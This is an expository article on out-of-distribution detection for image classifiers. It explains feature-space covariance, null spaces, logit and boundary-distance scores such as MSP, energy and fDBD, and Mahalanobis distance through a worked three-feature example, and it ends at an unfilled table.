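# How feature-space geometry and covariance structure govern out-of-distribution detection

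## What is out-of-distribution detection in feature space?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs to a trained machine-learning model that do not come from the distribution that produced its training data. Inputs that do come from that distribution are in-distribution (ID). An ordinary image classifier needs a separate detector because it divides its confidence among a fixed list of classes and cannot reject an input. It therefore assigns a picture of something outside the list to one of those classes, sometimes with near certainty. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that confidently classifies a crab as "clapping", although its training set contains nothing related to crabs.

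*OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, counts an image as OOD for a classifier when its true label is not among the training labels. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the enlarged successor, adds that a blurry photograph of a dog therefore stays in-distribution for a classifier with a dog class, however odd its pixels. It also formally defines a distribution as OOD if practically all of its probability sits in regions where the training distribution has practically none. This definition concerns inputs and labels, so it does not guarantee that a network will compute different features for OOD images. Two sets of images can have no picture in common and still produce overlapping features, and a detector that works from those features cannot then separate the sets.

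### Scores, thresholds and two measures

A detector assigns each input $x$ a scalar score $S(x)$. It flags the input as OOD if $S(x)$ is at least a threshold $\lambda$ and accepts it otherwise. (Some scores are instead high for familiar inputs, and negating them makes them fit this rule.) Choosing $\lambda$ requires no OOD data. Wang and colleagues follow the usual practice of setting $\lambda$ so that the detector accepts 95% of a held-out ID set. This fixes the false-alarm rate at 5% but doesn't determine how many OOD inputs the detector wrongly accepts.

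FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, is the share of OOD inputs accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better, and an uninformative score would accept 95% of OOD inputs. The other common measure, AUROC, is the area under the receiver operating characteristic, a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. It doesn't require choosing a threshold. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input has a more anomalous score than a randomly chosen ID input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. Both measures depend only on how a score ranks the inputs, so doubling every score, or taking logarithms when all scores are positive, changes neither.

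"False positive" has two meanings in this literature, because authors disagree on which inputs are the positives. Yang and colleagues treat ID inputs as positive, which gives the definition above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR@95 is the share of ID inputs that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to flag 95% of the OOD inputs. The two percentages can differ a lot for the same detector on the same data, but AUROC is the same under both conventions.

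### Near-OOD and far-OOD

Benchmarks divide OOD inputs into near-OOD, which closely resemble the training classes, and far-OOD, which clearly differ from them. CIFAR-10, for example, is a collection of very small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, birds and trucks. For a classifier trained on it, Zhang and colleagues use CIFAR-100 (the same kind of photograph, in other classes) and Tiny ImageNet as near-OOD, after removing 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images that overlapped with CIFAR. Their far-OOD sets are handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), textures and scenes.

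A detector's error rate can vary greatly with the OOD dataset. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) presents a detector built on CLIP, a model trained on images together with their captions. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, its FPR95 was 60.10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.01% on MNIST, so an average of the two would not describe its performance on either dataset.

Still, "near" is a loose term. ImageNet-1K's thousand classes are so varied that Zhang and colleagues saw no clear semantic boundary between near and far, so they sorted its OOD datasets by how well existing detectors performed on them. On ImageNet, near-OOD data is therefore harder to detect than far-OOD data partly by construction. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) instead measures distances between datasets using CLIP's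 internal representation and clusters them into near, mid and far. By this measure, the house-number images are a mid-range shift for CIFAR classifiers and a far shift for a Tiny ImageNet classifier.

Far-OOD inputs are not always easier to detect than near-OOD inputs. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-100 and scored inputs by the classifier's highest class probability. The average AUROC was 80.27% on the near-OOD sets and 77.76% on the far-OOD sets. "Far" describes the images themselves, and their distance from the training data in feature space depends on the network's features.

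### Features, logits and decision boundaries

A deep classifier uses a stack of layers to turn the input into a list of $d$ numbers, the feature vector $z$, and a final linear layer to turn $z$ into one number per class. Unless another layer is named, $z$ consists of the activations just before the final layer. It has 2,048 entries in ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and 768 in ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer. Feature space is the $d$-dimensional space that contains these vectors. A detector can work in this space without retraining the network, which is a large part of its practical appeal.

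The final layer consists of a weight matrix $W$, with one row $w_c$ for each class $c$, and a bias $b_c$ per class. The outputs, or logits, are

$$\ell_c = w_c \cdot z + b_c .$$

The softmax function converts logits into positive numbers that sum to one, which serve as class probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{\ell_c}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}} .$$

The predicted class is the one with the largest logit. Classes $i$ and $j$ tie where $(w_i - w_j)\cdot z + b_i - b_j = 0$, and this surface is a decision boundary wherever the tied logits are also the largest. Decision boundaries may be very contorted in image space, but they are flat in feature space, so the distance from a feature vector to the nearest boundary has a simple formula. Some detectors use this distance as a score.

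Information is lost at each step from features to logits to probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a score computed from them, such as the maximum softmax probability, does not change either. The energy score does change, because it is the logarithm of $\sum_c e^{\ell_c}$ (with a minus sign if high values are to mean anomalous). But any logit-based score, including energy, stays constant when features move in a direction that changes none of the logits. Wang and colleagues built their method around this loss of information. A score computed from the features $z$ can detect movement in those directions, but it needs some description of where training features normally lie.

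### How the training features vary

The simplest such description is a mean and a covariance. For $N$ training inputs with feature vectors $z_1, \dots, z_N$, let $\mu$ be their average. The total covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma_T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (z_i-\mu)(z_i-\mu)^\top .$$

The diagonal entries of the covariance matrix $\Sigma_T$ are the variances of the individual training features, and the other entries measure how pairs of features vary together. The variance of the training features along any unit vector $u$ is $u^\top \Sigma_T u$.

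An eigenvector of $\Sigma_T$ is a direction $u$ with $\Sigma_T u = \lambda u$, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the variance along it. (This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the threshold, although the letter is standard for both.) A $d$-dimensional feature space has $d$ mutually perpendicular eigenvectors, and the features are uncorrelated along them. These eigenvectors can serve as axes, ordered from the direction in which the training data spread most to the one in which they spread least. If an eigenvalue is zero, no training input departs from the mean in that direction.

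Features can spread in a given direction for two quite different reasons: the classes may have different means, or the members of one class may differ among themselves. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, compute a matrix for each. With $\mu_k$ the mean of class $k$ and $n_k$ the number of its members,

$$\Sigma_W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \sum_{i \in k} (z_i-\mu_k)(z_i-\mu_k)^\top, \qquad \Sigma_B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\mu_k-\mu)(\mu_k-\mu)^\top .$$

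The within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$ is the spread of features around their own class mean $\mu_k$, and the between-class covariance $\Sigma_B$ is the spread of the class means around the overall mean $\mu$. Their sum is the total covariance, $\Sigma_T = \Sigma_W + \Sigma_B$. This follows from writing each feature's deviation $z_i - \mu$ as $(z_i - \mu_k) + (\mu_k - \mu)$ and expanding its outer product with itself. The cross terms vanish because the deviations within each class sum to zero.

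Whether a direction has low variance depends on the choice of covariance matrix. A direction that separates tight, well-spaced classes has low variance within classes but high total variance. The choice of matrix affects any score that weights directions by their variance, such as the Mahalanobis distance, which divides each squared deviation by the training variance in its direction.

### A numerical example

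An example with three features is enough to show how these quantities differ. Let $z = (z_1, z_2, z_3)$, and suppose two equally frequent classes have means $(4, 0, 0)$ and $(-4, 0, 0)$. Within each class, the coordinates are independent and Gaussian with variances 1, 4 and 0.01, so their standard deviations are 1, 2 and 0.1. The logits are $z_1$ for the first class and $-z_1$ for the second, with no biases, so the decision boundary is the plane $z_1 = 0$.

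| Coordinate | Within-class variance | Between-class variance | Total variance | Do the logits depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | 1 | 16 | 17 | yes |
| $z_2$ | 4 | 0 | 4 | no |
| $z_3$ | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | no |

The overall mean is the origin, and each class mean lies 4 away from it along $z_1$, so the between-class variance is $4^2 = 16$. The classifier is very accurate because it misclassifies a point only if the point lies more than four standard deviations from its own class mean towards the other class, which happens about three times in 100,000.

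Because the coordinates are independent, the three axes are eigenvectors of both covariance matrices. $z_1$ has the largest total variance, but $z_2$ has the largest variance within classes. Only $z_3$ has a small variance by either measure.

### Three subspaces with similar names

Several detectors split feature space into a part that carries the main structure of the training data and a remainder, and measure how far an input's features extend into the remainder. Detectors define the remainder in at least three different ways, and papers do not consistently use distinct names for them.

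The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix with the largest eigenvalues span the principal subspace, and the remaining eigenvectors span the residual subspace. The weight matrix is not used, and the user chooses how many eigenvectors to keep in the principal subspace. If the example keeps the two of its three directions with the most total variance, the residual subspace is the $z_3$ axis. If it keeps only one, the residual subspace is the plane spanned by $z_2$ and $z_3$. Variance can also differ between directions within the residual subspace. *MaRS* (2026) reports that, for features from the image collection MIDOG, over 90% of the variance in the residual space was in fewer than a third of its directions.

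The classifier's null space is the set of directions $v$ with $Wv = 0$, so it depends only on the weights. Cook, Zare and Gader (2020) point out in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* that $W(z + tv) = Wz$ for any multiple $t$, so moving any distance along $v$ leaves every output unchanged. They add a strong pattern of null-space noise to an image, which changes the picture but not the network's output. In the example with features $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$, the null space is the whole plane of $z_2$ and $z_3$, even though the training features vary more along $z_2$ than they do within a class along $z_1$.

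The third remainder consists of the directions $v$ in which the class means do not differ, that is, those with $\Sigma_B v = 0$. In the example, this is again the plane of $z_2$ and $z_3$, but it matches the null space of the weights only because the weights point along the line between the class means. If the logits were instead $z_1 + z_3$ and $-(z_1 + z_3)$, the class means would still differ only in $z_1$, but moving along $z_3$ would change both logits, and the null space would become the plane spanned by $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(1, 0, -1)$.

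The three subspaces can have very different dimensions in a real network. A ResNet-50 with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes has a null space of at least 1,048 dimensions. ViT-B/16 has only 768 features for 1,000 classes, so its weight matrix may have no null space beyond the zero vector, and its class means may differ in every direction. Both networks have a residual subspace, because it is defined by choosing which eigenvectors to discard.

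When the exact subspace contains only the zero vector, some methods use an approximate one. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) uses the singular value decomposition of $W$ to rank directions by how much they contribute to the classifier's output, and separates "decisive" directions from "insignificant" ones. *WDiscOOD* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) works with class means instead, and ranks directions by the ratio of between-class to within-class variance. For ViT-B/16, it sets aside the top 500 directions. In the remaining directions, the class means hardly differ relative to the spread within classes. The paper explicitly contrasts this remainder with residuals taken from principal components and from classifier weights.

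In *ViM*, Wang and colleagues take the leading eigenvectors of a matrix computed from the training features and measure the part of a feature that lies outside their span. They treat the classifier's null space separately, under another score. For the principal subspace, they measure features from a point that absorbs the biases into the origin, not from the feature mean. In the example both points are the origin, so the choice makes no difference. Two papers wrongly equate *ViM*'s residual subspace with the null space. *NECO* (Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues, 2023) calls it a "null space" and writes the score as the length of the component that $W$ maps to zero. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) likewise describes the score as a projection onto the classifier's null space.

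*CORE* uses another remainder, the part of the feature vector perpendicular to the weight vector of the predicted class. The paper calls this the part that the classifier discards, which is accurate only for that class's logit. Changing this part can still change the other logits and, with many classes, the prediction.

The residual subspace, the null space and the directions along which class means are equal are easy to confuse because they coincide under neural collapse, provided the residual subspace is defined with the right cutoff. Neural collapse is a pattern late in training in which features shrink onto their class means and the weights align with those means. When collapse is incomplete, the three subspaces differ, and an input can deviate from the training data in one but not another.

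### Four test inputs

Suppose that the classifier in the example now receives four OOD inputs, with these feature vectors:

| Input | Features $(z_1, z_2, z_3)$ | Position |
|---|---|---|
| A | $(0.5, 2, 0)$ | close to the decision boundary, on the first class's side |
| B | $(4, 0, 1)$ | at the first class's mean except along $z_3$, where it is ten standard deviations out |
| C | $(9, 0, 0)$ | beyond the first class's mean, on the side away from the boundary |
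| D | $(4, 0, 0.1)$ | almost at the first class's mean, one standard deviation out along $z_3$ |

All four have a positive $z_1$, so the classifier assigns them to the first class. B and D lie in the same direction from the class mean and differ only in their distance from it. D's displacement is ordinary, since about a third of training inputs lie at least as far out along $z_3$. The image behind D is unfamiliar, but its features capture hardly any of what makes it unfamiliar.

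## What does distance from the decision boundary reveal?

The distance from a feature vector to the decision boundary is the size of the smallest change to the features that would make the classifier predict another class. This distance is useful for OOD detection if training places typical members of each class far from the boundaries, while unfamiliar inputs, which lack the distinguishing features of any class, more often fall closer to them. The simplest scores capture this distance only indirectly, through the logits.

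### Three scores computed from the logits

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability of the predicted class. The maximum logit is the logit of that class, and the energy $E$ combines all the logits:

$$\text{MSP} = \frac{e^{\ell_{\max}}}{\sum_c e^{\ell_c}}, \qquad \ell_{\max} = \max_c \ell_c, \qquad E = -\log \sum_c e^{\ell_c}.$$

A high maximum softmax probability (MSP) or maximum logit indicates a familiar input, while a high energy $E$ indicates an unfamiliar one. Taking the logarithm of the MSP gives $\log \text{MSP} = \ell_{\max} + E$, so any constant added to every logit cancels. For example, the logits $(5, 1)$ and $(2, -2)$ both give an MSP of 0.982, but their maximum logits are 5 and 2 and their energies are −5.02 and −2.02.

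Energy and maximum logit usually behave similarly. The sum in the energy has one term per class, none larger than $e^{\ell_{\max}}$, so with $C$ classes $-E$ lies between $\ell_{\max}$ and $\ell_{\max} + \log C$. It approaches the upper bound only when many classes have logits close to the maximum.

In the numerical example, the logits are $z_1$ and $-z_1$, so MSP is $1/(1+e^{-2|z_1|})$. All three scores depend only on $|z_1|$ and rank all inputs in the same order, so their AUROC and FPR95 are identical. With more than two classes, the rankings can differ.

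### From a logit gap to a distance

Let $i$ be the predicted class and $c$ another class. The gap between their logits, $\ell_i - \ell_c$, is zero on the hyperplane where the two classes tie. A displacement $\delta$ of the features changes the gap by $(w_i - w_c)\cdot\delta$. The size of this change is at most $\|w_i - w_c\|\,\|\delta\|$, and it reaches that maximum when $\delta$ is parallel to $w_i - w_c$. The shortest displacement that closes the gap therefore has length

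$$\tilde D_c(z) = \frac{\ell_i - \ell_c}{\|w_i - w_c\|}.$$

Dividing the logit gap between two classes by the length of their weight difference matters when some classes have similar weight vectors. If the gap is 1 and the weight difference has length 0.5, the hyperplane is 2 away. A larger gap of 3 with a weight difference of length 6 puts the hyperplane only 0.5 away.

MSP can be rewritten in terms of these distances:

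$$\text{MSP} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{c \neq i} e^{-\|w_i - w_c\|\,\tilde D_c(z)}} .$$

MSP is thus already a measure of boundary distance, though one in which the classes with the smallest logit gaps contribute nearly everything.

The hyperplane where $i$ and $c$ tie is not always a decision boundary, because a third class may have a higher logit there. *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (Liu and Qin, 2024) defines the distance to class $c$ as the length of the shortest displacement that makes the classifier predict $c$, and proves that $\tilde D_c$ never exceeds this distance. The classifier predicts $c$ only where $c$ has a higher logit than every other class, including $i$. These points are a subset of the points where $c$ has a higher logit than $i$, and the distance to a subset cannot be shorter than the distance to the whole set.

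An example with one feature shows that the bound can be smaller than the true distance. Suppose three classes have logits $z$, $1$ and $-z$, and the input is at $z = 3$, where the classifier predicts the first class. The first and third classes tie at $z = 0$, so $\tilde D = 3$ for the third class. But the second class has the largest logit at $z = 0$, and the classifier predicts the third only below $z = -1$, so the true distance is 4.

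The bound is exact for the nearest hyperplane. All the other hyperplanes are at least as far away, so the shortest path to the nearest one crosses none of them and ends on the edge of the competing class's region. The smallest $\tilde D_c$ therefore equals the distance to the decision boundary, and only the distances to the other classes can be underestimates.

Each class's region in feature space is an intersection of half-spaces and therefore convex, so finding the exact distance is an ordinary optimisation problem. Liu and Qin mistakenly attribute the lack of an exact formula for those distances to the regions being non-convex in general. In the preprint *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning*, Yousefzadeh (2023) solves such a problem in about 50 milliseconds on a GPU, in a 1,000-dimensional space taken from a Swin Transformer (a vision transformer). Yousefzadeh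 also points out that some pairs of classes may share no boundary, so features moving from one to the other must pass through a third class.

Liu and Qin found that a CIFAR-10 classifier took 0.53 milliseconds per image with or without the formula. They also checked the formula against an iterative adversarial search, which took 992 milliseconds per image and class and never underestimates the distance. The two values differed by less than 1.5%, so the true distance must have been within that margin of the formula's value.

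### The fDBD score

Their detector, fDBD (fast decision boundary based detector), averages the distances over all classes except the predicted one and divides by the distance from the mean $\mu$ of the training features:

$$\text{fDBD}(z) = \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c \neq i} \frac{\tilde D_c(z)}{\|z - \mu\|} .$$

A low value indicates an OOD input. The denominator comes from an observation about CIFAR-10 features. Liu and Qin grouped the features by distance from the mean and found that the average boundary distance grows with distance from the mean, for both ID and OOD inputs. An OOD input far from the mean could therefore have the same boundary distance as an ID input close to the mean, but ID and OOD inputs separated much better within a group.

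The distance from the mean is a poor OOD detector on its own. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, its AUROC was between 42% and 59% on four OOD datasets. Dividing the average boundary distance by the distance from the mean still raised AUROC from 90.5% to 93.7% on the nature photographs of iNaturalist and from 86.8% to 92.1% on textures. The gain was less than 1.5 points on two datasets of scenes.

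If all logits are equal at $\mu$, every tie hyperplane passes through $\mu$, and each term of the average is the cosine of the angle between $z - \mu$ and $w_i - w_c$. fDBD then measures only the direction of the features from the mean. A real classifier may not satisfy this condition exactly, but the training mean is a natural place for the logits to be equal. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, cannot compute the mean of a language model's training features, so they substitute the point where the logits differ least from one another. If the model's output layer has no biases, this point is the origin.

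Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe fDBD as the distance to the nearest boundary, but the formula they print averages the distances over all classes. Liu and Qin tested averages of the $k$ smallest distances on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and performance improved as $k$ grew, so they kept all of them. Using every distance was not best when Liu and colleagues treated each possible next token (word-piece) of a language model as a class and used fDBD to detect wrong answers. On commonsense questions, with the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, AUROC was 68.6% with one alternative token, 69.2% with 1,000 likely ones and 68.2% with the entire vocabulary. They attribute the drop to boundaries with irrelevant tokens, which are always far away and dilute the average. The differences are so small that the choice of $k$ hardly matters in this test.

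*Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance* (Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2025) replaces the estimate $\tilde D_c$ with the distance to a counterfactual, a changed feature vector that the classifier assigns to class $c$, and keeps fDBD's denominator. On CIFAR-100, the better of its two variants reduced FPR95 from fDBD's 51.4% to 13.8%, but on CIFAR-10 both variants had a higher FPR95 than fDBD. The paper credits the improvement to more precise distances, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.5% error of $\tilde D_c$ unless that error is far larger with 100 classes. A likelier reason is that the paper's search methods are based on nearest neighbours, so the distances they return depend on where actual examples of other classes lie as well as on where the boundary is.

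### The four test inputs

In the numerical example, $w_1 - w_2 = (2, 0, 0)$ and the logit gap is $2z_1$ for an input assigned to the first class, so the boundary distance is $z_1$. The training mean is the origin, where the logits tie, so fDBD is $z_1/\|z\|$. The table includes an ordinary ID point for comparison. The last row of the table gives the threshold, computed from the Gaussian classes, at which each score accepts 95% of ID inputs.

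| Input | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy | fDBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A $(0.5, 2, 0)$ | 0.731 | 0.5 | −0.81 | 0.24 |
| B $(4, 0, 1)$ | 0.9997 | 4 | −4.00 | 0.97 |
| C $(9, 0, 0)$ | 1.0000 | 9 | −9.00 | 1.00 |
| D $(4, 0, 0.1)$ | 0.9997 | 4 | −4.00 | 0.9997 |
| ID point $(4, 2, 0)$ | 0.9997 | 4 | −4.00 | 0.89 |
| Threshold | 0.991 | 2.36 | −2.36 | 0.66 |

Every score flags A and accepts B, C and D. B passes easily, since about 62% of ID inputs have a lower fDBD than B and so look less familiar. Accepting D is expected because its features are ordinary, but B is ten standard deviations out along $z_3$ and C is five standard deviations from its class mean along $z_1$.

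### What the theory behind fDBD assumes

Liu and Qin support the score with two propositions about an idealised feature space. Each class is a Gaussian with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The overall mean is at the origin, and the class means are equally far from it and equally spaced around it. The decision boundaries lie midway between the class means. Liu and Qin assume that OOD features lie outside a "dense region" made up of balls with radius $2\sigma$ around the class means. Each ball fits inside its class's decision region.

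Proposition 5.1 justifies the denominator by showing that the average distance to the nearest boundary, taken over a sphere of radius $r$ around the overall mean, increases with $r$. This is because all the boundaries pass through the origin, so doubling a feature vector doubles its distance to the nearest boundary.

Proposition 5.2 compares ID and OOD features at the same radius, for $\sigma < r < 5\sigma$. The part of the sphere inside the dense region is farther from the decision boundary on average than the part outside. The argument is that the distance to a boundary falls steadily along an arc on the sphere from a class mean towards that boundary.

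Equal variance is the most restrictive assumption here because it rules out low-variance directions. Fitting a single variance to the numerical example gives $\sigma \approx 1.29$, the square root of the average of 1, 4 and 0.01. The dense region then extends 2.58 from each class mean. B is 1 away from its class mean and D is also inside the dense region, so both are in-distribution under this model. C is outside the region, but its radius of 9 exceeds Proposition 5.2's limit of $5\sigma \approx 6.5$. A is therefore the only OOD input that the proposition covers, and it is the one that fDBD flags.

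The dense region also becomes less plausible as the number of features grows. In three dimensions, a ball of radius $2\sigma$ contains 74% of a Gaussian class. In 2,048 dimensions, the size of ResNet-50's feature space, a typical member lies about $45\sigma$ from the class mean, and practically none lies within $2\sigma$, or even within $5\sigma$, where the comparison stops. Taken literally, the proposition then describes a part of feature space that contains almost no data.

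Both propositions also average uniformly over pieces of a sphere rather than over the features a network produces, and they concern only the nearest boundary, while fDBD averages over all classes. A third result, in the appendix, does not assume the Gaussian model. If ID and OOD features have the same distribution of distances from the mean, then comparing boundary distances at a fixed distance from the mean separates the two groups at least as well as comparing them without fixing that distance. Separation here is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Dividing by the distance from the mean approximates this comparison when boundary distance grows in proportion to it. The improvement on ImageNet is still better evidence for the denominator.

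### Movement that changes no logit

B passes as in-distribution under the classifiers' scores because its displacement along $z_3$ lies in the null space of $W$ and so changes no logit. Any logit-based score has the form $h(Wz + b)$, so this displacement leaves it unchanged, and no recalibration, temperature or combination of logits can make it detect the displacement.

Like MSP, the distances $\tilde D_c$ depend only on differences between logits, so they do not change when a movement in feature space adds the same amount to every logit.

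fDBD responds to null-space movement through its denominator alone. Suppose a null-space step of length $t$ is perpendicular to $z - \mu$, and write $r = \|z - \mu\|$. The step multiplies fDBD by

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2 + t^2}} \approx 1 - \frac{t^2}{2r^2} .$$

A step a tenth as long as $r$ lowers the score by half a percent. B's step along $z_3$ is a quarter of $r$ and lowers it by 3%. Because the denominator uses plain Euclidean length, a step of 1 counts the same along $z_2$ and $z_3$, though it is half a standard deviation along $z_2$ and ten along $z_3$. An input with $z_1 = 4$ and $z_2 = 0$ would need a $z_3$ of about 4.5, or 45 standard deviations, to fall below the threshold of 0.66.

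Null-space movement can also raise fDBD. Moving the ID point $(4, 2, 0)$ to $(4, 0, 0)$ changes no logit but brings it closer to the overall mean, which increases the score from 0.89 to 1. The denominator is thus a weak and sometimes misleading measure of null-space movement. Other scores measure the null-space component directly.

*FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues, ICCV 2025) examines the same weakness in the energy score and adds a second, milder one. When features move a distance of at least $m$ perpendicular to the null space, the smallest possible change in the logits has length $m\,\sigma_{\min}$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero singular value of the weight matrix. If $\sigma_{\min}$ is small, features can move a long way in the corresponding direction while the logits barely change.

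The proposed remedies are an extra linear layer that reduces the number of features before the classifier, and a training penalty that increases $\sigma_{\min}$. Isaac-Medina and colleagues tested them on detectors that learn from artificial outliers, including VOS, which creates them in feature space, and Dream-OOD, which generates them as images with a diffusion model. For VOS on CIFAR-10, reducing 128 features to 96 and adding the penalty lowered the average FPR95 from 33.7% to 28.2%. For Dream-OOD on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, reducing 512 features to 100 and adding the penalty lowered it from 39.3% to 36.5%.

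The remedies sometimes hurt performance. Cutting the number of CIFAR-10 features to 10, the same as the number of classes, raised FPR95 to 37.6% and lowered the classifier's accuracy from 94.8% to 92.0%. On the ImageNet subset, using the penalty without the extra layer raised FPR95 to about 65%. The paper suggests that the penalty disturbed a feature space already formed in pre-training.

These results do not show that a smaller null space caused the improvements. With 96 features and 10 classes, the best CIFAR-10 model still has a null space of at least 86 dimensions. The extra layer is linear, so the combined map from the original 128 features to the 10 logits has a null space of at least 118 dimensions, regardless of the extra layer's width. The layer only discards some of these directions one step earlier. Any improvement must come from the features the network learns when trained this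 way.

Energy would be insensitive to some feature directions even if the classifier had no null space. Energy is a single number, so different logits can have the same energy, as $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ do. The gradient of $-E$ with respect to the features is $\sum_c p_c w_c$, which is close to $w_i$ when the classifier is confident of class $i$. Small movements perpendicular to this gradient leave the energy almost unchanged. The lower limit $m\,\sigma_{\min}$ therefore guarantees a change in the logits but not in the energy.

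### Far from the boundary on the confident side

C fails for a different reason, since its movement changes the logits a great deal. Its feature vector is the first class's mean multiplied by 2.25. If a classifier has no biases, multiplying $z$ by a factor $\alpha > 1$ multiplies every logit gap by $\alpha$, and

$$\text{MSP}(\alpha z) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{c \neq i} e^{-\alpha(\ell_i - \ell_c)}}$$

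approaches 1 as $\alpha$ grows. The maximum logit grows in proportion to $\alpha$ when it is positive, as it is for C, and the energy falls. fDBD does not react to the factor at all when the mean is at the origin, and C already has the highest possible value of 1. A threshold strict enough to reject C would reject practically every ID input too.

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, compare the length of the feature vector to a temperature setting, since longer vectors produce sharper probabilities. They cite a 2019 proof by Hein and others that magnifying an input enough can produce arbitrarily high confidence in networks with the common ReLU activation (which replaces negative values with zero). Two-dimensional plots of classifiers often show confidence rising steadily in regions far from any training point.

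Pearce and colleagues argue that such plots are a poor guide to deep networks. In two dimensions, the easiest way to make an outlier is to scale up a training example's coordinates. Pixel values have an upper limit, so unfamiliar photographs are not normally scaled-up versions of familiar ones. A two-dimensional input also gives a network little to extract. A deep image network learns filters for the patterns that distinguish its classes, and unfamiliar images tend to activate those filters weakly or in unusual combinations. The resulting feature vectors are often shorter and less aligned with any class's weight vector, which brings them closer to the boundaries. The typical OOD image would therefore resemble A more than C.

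In one supporting experiment, Pearce and colleagues gave more than 100 million random patterns to a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits shrunk to 9 × 9 black-and-white pixels. The patterns it classified with the highest confidence were noisy but contained recognisable features of the digits. This is suggestive, but random patterns are mostly noise, so the result provides little evidence about well-formed images of things other than digits.

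A second experiment measured how often confident extrapolation causes detection errors. Pearce and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on each of five small-image datasets and used the other four as OOD data. A score based on the entropy of the softmax probabilities, which is high when they are spread across classes, averaged an AUROC of 88.4%. A density estimate fitted to the same features averaged 92.6%. They attribute the 4.2-point difference mainly to OOD features in high-confidence regions, as with C, and the 7.4 points still missing from a perfect score to OOD features that overlap with the training features.

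This split depends on the dataset and the density estimate. For Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, extrapolation accounted for 9.7 points and overlap for 1.5. For CIFAR-100, the figures were 2.0 and 17.5. Any error in the density estimate also counts as overlap, so 7.4 is at best an upper estimate, and some of the apparent overlap may be movement in directions the estimate weighted badly. The experiments are from 2021 and use unrelated datasets as OOD data, a limitation the paper acknowledges. In these experiments, C's kind of failure looks less common than the two-dimensional plots suggest, but not rare.

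To recognise such cases, Yousefzadeh uses both boundary distance and the distance to the convex hull of each class's training features, the smallest convex region containing them. C lies farther along $z_1$ than almost any training example, so it would normally fall outside its class's hull, however far it is from the boundary. But the method first compresses the features using the singular value decomposition of the weight matrix. For a Swin Transformer with 1,536 features and 1,000 classes, it keeps 1,000 directions and drops 536. The dropped directions all lie in the classifier's null space, so movement along them does not change the hull distance either.

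## Why does Mahalanobis distance react to low-variance directions?

Mahalanobis distance divides the squared deviation in each direction by the training variance in that direction, so the same displacement adds more to the distance where the training features vary less. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) uses this distance to detect abnormal inputs to trained classifiers. The method scores features rather than logits, so it can flag input B, which every logit-based detector accepts.

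### The detector

The detector needs the mean $\mu_k$ of each class's training features and a single within-class covariance matrix $\Sigma_W$ for all classes. The score is the squared distance to the closest class mean:

$$M(z) = \min_k\,(z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma_W^{-1}(z-\mu_k) .$$

A high value indicates an unfamiliar input. Lee and colleagues negate the value, so their high values indicate familiar inputs. This basic version requires no retraining and has no settings to tune.

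Using one covariance matrix for all classes means assuming that they have the same shape and orientation in feature space and differ only in position. This strong assumption makes the matrix much easier to estimate. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and a ResNet-34 produces 512 features. A covariance matrix computed from one class's 500 images has a rank of at most 499, so the 512 × 512 matrix has no inverse. The shared matrix uses all 50,000 images.

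### One term per eigenvector

Let $u_1, \dots, u_d$ be the eigenvectors of $\Sigma_W$ and $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ their eigenvalues, all positive. With the eigenvectors as the columns of a matrix $U$ and the eigenvalues on the diagonal of $\Lambda$, the covariance is $\Sigma_W = U\Lambda U^\top$. The eigenvectors are perpendicular and have unit length, so the inverse is $U\Lambda^{-1}U^\top$, and the squared distance to the mean of class $k$ becomes

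$$(z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma_W^{-1}(z-\mu_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\big(u_i\cdot(z-\mu_k)\big)^2}{\lambda_i} .$$

Each term is the squared number of standard deviations between the input and the class mean along one eigenvector. In the numerical example, a one-unit step from the class mean along $z_2$ adds 0.25 to the squared distance, while the same step adds 1 along $z_1$ and 100 along $z_3$.

The table gives the three terms for each of the four test inputs, measured from the first class's mean, which is the closest class mean to all of them. The last column is the squared Euclidean distance, which sums the squared differences without dividing by $\lambda_i$.

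| Input | $z_1$ term | $z_2$ term | $z_3$ term | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Squared Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
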